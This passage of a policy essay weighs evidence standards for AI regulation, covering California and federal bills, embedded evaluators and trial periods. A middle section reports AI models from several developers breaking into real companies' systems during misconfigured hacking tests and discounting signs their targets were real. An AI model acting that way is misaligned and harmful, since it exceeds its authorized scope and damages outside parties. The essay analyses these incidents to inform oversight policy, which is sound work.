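Now suppose that a reporting rule costs $50 million and gives officials a one-in-ten chance of spotting a dangerous model and blocking it in time. If the model is dangerous, the rule is worth a tenth of $90 billion, or $9 billion, minus its cost. The threshold is

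0.05 / (8.95 + 0.05) = 0.6%.

The low threshold makes sense only if officials can and will act on the reports. If they would never block a model, the rule would cost $50 million without preventing any harm. Process rules therefore work best when legislators also decide what officials should do with the results.

The burden on companies varies a lot between measures. Casper and colleagues consider the harm from registering a few companies unnecessarily "practically negligible", which seems right for a form that takes a day to complete. Audits are more intrusive. When a federal draft proposed them in June 2026, Patrick Hedger of the technology trade group NetChoice said they could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Casper and colleagues note that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this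 work voluntarily. That reduces the extra burden on those developers, but not on a smaller company that had made no such promise.

Another objection is regulatory creep, the worry that reporting rules will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that it would happen because the reports had persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. This is a good answer if officials read the evidence fairly. A company might still reasonably fear that officials will punish developers who disclose the most and overlook those who disclose the least. That fear makes voluntary reporting less reliable and strengthens the case for requiring every developer to report.

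Their most personal charge is that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement had for-profit ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note later added to the statement said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them, and the July 2025 version did disclose industry ties. Readers should have had this information from the start, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also set recent quotations about AI beside statements that defended tobacco and fossil fuels, to show the resemblance. The resemblance proves little, because "We need more evidence" can be an excuse in one dispute and a sound judgment in another.

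People who favour process rules have industry ties too. Two contributors to a sympathetic report on California's law have since joined AI companies, one Anthropic and the other OpenAI.

### The evidence dilemma and SB 53

The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The second edition, published in February 2026, describes the dilemma again. It is worse for AI than for most technologies because models change faster than researchers can study them, as happened during the Active Site trial.

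After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, also signed the July 2025 statement. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, used historical cases to argue for early disclosure rules. The internet's designers made early security choices that were hard to change later. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies knew more about the harm from their products than they told the public.

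These cases support the idea that companies can hold crucial evidence. They are a poor guide to how often early warnings are right, because in each of them the danger proved real. A fair sample would also include warnings about risks that later came to look smaller. In the 1970s, for example, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments because they feared accidents, and regulators relaxed the resulting rules within a few years.

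Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report's general approach. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on new models before release, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. It covers about half the measures Casper and colleagues had listed, but not registration or mandatory independent audits.

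*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The law trusts companies to design their own precautions but lets the government check them, an approach the paper traces to the California report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the focus on transparency was also partly a response to the political fight over SB 1047, and that the new state bills avoided SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. Process rules were therefore attractive both because evidence was scarce and because companies objected to them less.

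### Models that broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to report a kind of evidence that did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,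 but it found no attempt at concealment.

Meta confirmed a similar case (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google did too, and its model had entered three companies' systems (Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). By November, California's announcement referred to dozens of such incidents (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026).

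Establishing that the models caused these break-ins does not require a control group. As with bowel perforations after a colonoscopy, the event almost never happens without the suspected cause, since a model cannot hack a company's systems unless someone is running it. The incidents also involved models from several developers, so a fault specific to one company is an unlikely explanation. They are good evidence that containment sometimes fails and that a model can do unauthorized damage when it does.

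The incidents are weaker evidence about a model's goals or how it would behave elsewhere. These were hacking tests, so the models attacked because someone had told them to. A human security tester given the wrong address might also break into the wrong company, though most would stop when they noticed the mistake. The incidents do not show that a model would start an attack without being asked, or resist people who tried to stop it.

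The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. Four break-ins would be alarming in a thousand tests but would suggest a rare fault in ten million. Reports could also rise because companies had started searching their records after the first case became public.

Researchers can investigate part of this directly, because nobody is harmed if a model attacks an imitation company on a sealed network. They could randomly vary how real the target appears and count how often the model stops. To be 95% confident that a model attacks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, they would need about 30,000 tests in a row without an attack. Running that many tests is feasible with software, though it would be impossible with human volunteers. The main weakness is that a model might recognise the imitation and behave better than it would with a real company.

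Extrapolating from small incidents to a catastrophe is much harder. Suppose AI models cause 100 incidents a year that each do at least $100,000 of damage. The number that do at least $1 billion of damage depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as the damage grows.

| Each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents | Expected frequency of incidents of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|
| About 3 times rarer | Once a year |
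| 10 times rarer | Once a century |
| About 32 times rarer | Once in 10,000 years |

All three rows have the same number of small incidents. Many years of records might show which row was closest to the truth, but only if models stayed much the same over that time. A catastrophe might also happen in a different way, for example if a terrorist used a model that was working as designed.

The incidents also exposed a gap in California's reporting rules. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state's definitions of a critical safety incident require either actual harm, such as death or injury, or a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. Anthropic's four cases seem to have involved neither, so SB 53 may not have required the company to report them. A law meant to collect early warnings could therefore miss some of the most informative ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, a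 bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Investigators could use those records to check a company's account of what happened.

### From disclosure to shutdown powers

The incidents changed the politics quickly. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, call for the state to set safety standards itself, require independent testing and order an emergency shutdown when necessary. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to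 move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

California moved from a disclosure law to proposed shutdown powers in about 14 months. Critics of process rules had predicted this regulatory creep, but it is also what Casper and colleagues said should happen if new evidence persuaded people. The evidence showed that companies had failed to contain their models, not that a model was about to kill anyone, so it supports independent testing more strongly than limits on self-improvement.

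Advocates in Washington drew a broader conclusion from the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. In an open letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that these should make it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents alone are not enough evidence for that claim. The groups' demand that the government, not the companies, set binding standards is easier to defend, because some companies discovered their own containment failures late, which shows why someone else should check.

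Some bills would still mainly gather evidence. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can develop new models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. At the other extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Officials applying such a ban would not have to show that a particular model was dangerous, because legislators would already have judged the whole class of models dangerous.

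### What the federal bills would require before blocking a model

Three broader bills were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic had circulated its own draft in October (Bot Mutiny 2026: *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*).

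| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | It poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | The government considers it dangerous, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
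| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | It seems unacceptably dangerous, judged partly by government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The developer has not obtained approval to release it |

The word "imminent" makes Anthropic's standard by far the hardest to meet. On the biosecurity forecasts described earlier, a model with large laboratory uplift would add outbreak risk costing an average of $4 billion a year, but an outbreak would not be imminent. The earlier FRONTIER text used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk, but required the risk to be "foreseeable and material" (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The same model could plausibly meet that definition.

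A narrow standard stops officials from blocking a model on vague suspicion or for political reasons, and companies can predict how it will apply. In Anthropic's draft, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The draft would work better in an emergency, when an attack is under way, than for deciding whether to release a model.

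Supporters of FRONTIER base their case on the difficulty of measuring AI. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued for competing verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, over detailed rules that soon become outdated. Verifiers could update their tests faster than Congress could amend a law. But if developers choose and pay them, verifiers who are easy to satisfy may get more business. Real-world outcomes are also a weak check on verifiers when the outcome that matters is a disaster that may happen once a century or never, because a careless verifier could keep a perfect record for decades.

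The other proposals let a model go on sale unless someone finds a reason to stop it. MONITOR would reverse that burden of proof and keep a model off the market if evidence were missing, as American law already does with e-cigarettes. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Licensing protects the public when officials know little, but its fairness depends on what counts as enough evidence. No developer can prove that a model will never contribute to a disaster, so a regulator that demanded such proof could refuse every application.

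SAFE AI would let officials act before anyone could establish how large a risk is. The bill would allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and to require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Its sponsors see these powers as a response to the summer's incidents. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models hacked other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

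SAFE AI has a separate emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That standard is about as demanding as Anthropic's, but it would be only one of several grounds for acting. A temporary halt also needs less evidence than a permanent ban, because officials can lift it if the fear proves unfounded.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the Secretary would lack much of the testing meant to show which models to halt.

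## Trial periods, staged release and built-in evaluation in AI policy

While Congress debates when officials may block a model, companies and governments have started using trial periods, early access and outside evaluators. Some of these arrangements resemble the three-year exemption that let Insite open on condition that researchers evaluated it. Such a pilot can answer a causal question only if someone chooses the outcome in advance, measures it before the pilot starts, and compares the results with people or places outside the pilot. The evaluator should be independent of whoever runs the pilot, and the permission should expire on a set date unless renewed.

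### Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union

Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) defines a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space where companies test new products in real-world conditions before selling them. The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, requires every member country to have at least one for AI, alone or with other countries, originally by August 2026. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to changes simplifying some of the rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

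A company entering a sandbox agrees a plan for a limited period with the national authority. The authority supervises the tests, can stop them if it sees a serious risk that nobody can reduce, and writes a report at the end. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone it harms. Each authority must also report every year on incidents and lessons.

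The EU AI Act does not require regulatory sandboxes to include a baseline or a comparison group, and much of their work concerns whether a product complies with the law. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in April 2025, and later published guides to complying with the Act. The guides are useful, especially to small companies, but they cannot show whether a hiring program treats applicants better than the recruiters it replaces. To find out, the authority would have to record recruiters' decisions before the test and let recruiters keep deciding some randomly chosen applications during it.

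On 4 December 2026, EU countries agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all industries. Participating companies can receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Such exemptions are closer to what Insite received. But under the agreement, countries are also meant to keep the administrative burden low, which may discourage them from demanding a proper evaluation.

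### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first and to more later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November. At the time of the November release, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Such a finding is reassuring only if the early users resemble the later ones. Companies often choose early users they trust, who will probably misuse a model less than the public would. Even a representative group can be too small to reveal a rare harm. If none of 10,000 early users is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), or 240,000 people among 800 million users.

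A staged release also differs from a pilot in its default outcome. Insite would have lost its exemption if the government had done nothing, whereas a staged release usually expands to more users unless someone finds a reason to stop it.

### Thirty days of government access

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice, partly because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

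Officials could use an older model as a baseline and test whether the new one is more dangerous. But in November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders cannot check which outcomes officials measure or what result would make them object.

Thirty days is long enough for written tests and many hacking exercises, but not for a laboratory study like Active Site's, which took eight weeks. Starting the tests earlier would help. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that since GPT-4 the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things.

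Testing just before release can miss harm that happens during development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because the problem arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.

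### Evaluators inside Anthropic

As a remedy, Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them with the examiners whom regulators station at large banks, according to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026).

The publication terms are fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The comparison with bank examiners still overstates METR's authority, because examiners have legal powers, while METR has only the access that Anthropic agreed to give it.

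METR had already begun studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

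Anthropic's earlier pace provided a baseline, but no similar company was doing the same research without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance, a figure that rests largely on judgment.

Readers cannot check much of that judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than the October terms give it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern, and METR could at least disclose which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

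In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone outside Anthropic could not have reached that conclusion from the public report alone, so giving the evaluators access produced new information even with the redactions.

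### Shorter pilots at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, is narrower. It has four participants:

- *Apollo Research* is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas to examine, from the incentives created in training to behaviour inside the company.
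- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.
- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- *Goodfire*, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

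Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks that the programme falls short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

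Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

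Critics also want evaluators to see what employees tell one another. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

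The end dates of these pilots apply only to the evaluators' access. OpenAI can keep training and using its models after Transluce's six weeks are over, regardless of the report's findings.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposed legislation would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

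The 90-day wait could give evaluators time to study a model before it speeds up the company's research. METR's 11-week study would barely fit, and Apollo's four-month pilot would not. Evaluators would therefore need access and agreed tests on the first day.

A fixed waiting period also lets an activity begin when the period ends, even if nobody has finished the tests, whereas the activity would have to stop if a temporary permission expired with the tests unfinished. A government could remove this weakness by requiring completed tests before approval, but the company would then need protection against officials who delay the tests indefinitely.

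The table compares these arrangements with Insite.

| Arrangement | Baseline | Comparison group | Outcome | Evaluator | What ends on a set date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insite | Yes | Other drug users and other areas | Several health and social effects | A separate research centre | Permission to operate |
| EU sandbox | Not required | Not required | Mainly safety and legal compliance | The regulator | The supervised test |
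| Staged release | Possible | Possible, if some users wait | Chosen by the company | Usually the company | Usually nothing |
| US early access | Possible, using older models | None built in | Not public | The government | The review period |
| Embedded evaluators | Available for some questions | Usually none | Agreed topics | Outside groups, on the company's terms | At OpenAI, the evaluators' access |
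| Amodei's wait | Possible | None built in | Would need defining | Outside testers | The restriction on the model |

### What Italy's ChatGPT ban showed

Researchers can sometimes learn from an interruption that nobody planned as a study. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used difference-in-differences to compare Italian programmers with those in other European countries. Their data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

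*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the study, covered about 8,000 users and compared Italy with Austria and France. It reported a temporary fall in the chance that an Italian developer affiliated with an organisation would publish a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance, normally about 2.4%, fell by around half for two working days and then recovered. Other measures of the developers' output did not change significantly.

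Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that version with a study of more than 36,000 users. They added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the ban. Total output did not change significantly after the ban. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty answers that they could not recognise as wrong, though it may just have distracted them.

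Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4%, and they took up fewer new programming languages. Access to ChatGPT helped beginners' output most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

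Chance probably does not explain the whole difference. In the 2024 study, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of programmers active on a given day runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, which excludes a 6.4% fall. But Bonabi and colleagues counted how much programmers did, not only whether they were active. Beginners may also have gained briefly from losing ChatGPT and then struggled as the weeks passed. In the 2024 study, their gain peaked two days after the ban and then shrank.

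The ban was also incomplete. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban. So did the use of Tor bridges, which hide a connection from censors. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on similar technology, or rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard. The studies therefore estimate the effect of making one product harder to reach, which is smaller than the effect of removing access to AI altogether.

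### The withdrawal of June 2026

A similar opportunity arose on 12 June 2026. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. Researchers could use those 19 days to study how the models affected work, but copying the Italian design would be difficult because, if the models disappeared everywhere at once, no other country could serve as the comparison group.

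Researchers could instead compare Anthropic's customers by how heavily they had relied on the two models. If heavy users' output fell more than light users' and recovered in July, losing the models would be a likely cause. Anthropic has the usage records for this comparison. But many customers probably switched to an older Claude model or a rival's product, so the result would again show only the effect of losing one product.

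The withdrawal could reveal much less about whether it prevented serious harm. Suppose that the two models would normally have caused ten serious incidents a year. In 19 days, the expected number is

10 × 19 / 365 = 0.52.

There would then be a 59% chance of no incidents in that period even if the models had stayed available, so a June without incidents would not show that the withdrawal had worked.

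### Giving some users access later

A company could produce better evidence by planning such a comparison. It could choose half of its regions or user groups by lottery, give them a new model immediately and the rest two months later, and compare the two halves. Without the lottery, a company might launch first in countries with light regulation, and the difference in regulation would distort the comparison.

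Workarounds would weaken the comparison. Suppose 40% of people in the early regions use the model, but 10% in the late regions reach it through a VPN. The difference in use is 30 percentage points instead of 40, so the measured effect shrinks by a quarter, and detecting it would take about 1.8 times as many people.

Spillover is harder to fix. If an early user uses the model to hack a company in a region that doesn't have access yet, the harm appears in the comparison group. Delayed access therefore works better for studying harm to the users themselves, such as loneliness or dependence, than for studying cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even harm to users can spread, for instance when a teenager with access shows a chatbot's advice to a friend who has no access.

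Frequent updates also make slow effects harder to study. If a company changes its model every month and an effect takes three months to appear, early users will have tried several versions before anyone can measure the effect. The company could keep some users on one version for the whole study, but it would be hard to justify withholding a fix for a serious danger from them. A more practical approach is to decide beforehand which safety fixes everyone will receive and postpone other changes until the study ends.

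### Objections to trial periods

One objection is that pilots can become permanent. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes the rules less stable. Companies cannot plan well if every rule is provisional, and officials may keep extending a pilot because ending it is awkward.

Governments can write an end date into the permission for a pilot and state what result would justify renewal. But ending a pilot can cause harm, as Dutch researchers found when heroin patients deteriorated after their treatment ended. A trial of a companion chatbot would need a plan for people who had come to depend on it. The permission should also cover the developer's later models if they are similar enough, since the company may replace the original before the trial ends.

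Politicians can also use a trial to postpone a decision. Canada's government asked for Canadian evidence on prescribed heroin, but did not make heroin a regular treatment after a trial produced that evidence. Specifying in advance which result would trigger action makes such delay harder, though a government can still break its word. A temporary safeguard can protect people until a decision is made.

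The objection about irreversible harm is the hardest to answer. A trial limits a danger only if someone can stop the trial in time. Anthropic could withdraw its two models in June because people used them through the company's computers, but it could not have withdrawn copies that users had downloaded.

Researchers can avoid some of the danger by testing models on simulated networks and harmless laboratory tasks. They can also test a model on company-controlled computers before allowing anyone to download it. But if the feared harm is a model escaping control during development, a trial inside the company may expose people to that harm. Regulators would then have to rely on evidence from weaker models and imperfect substitutes to decide whether to allow the trial.
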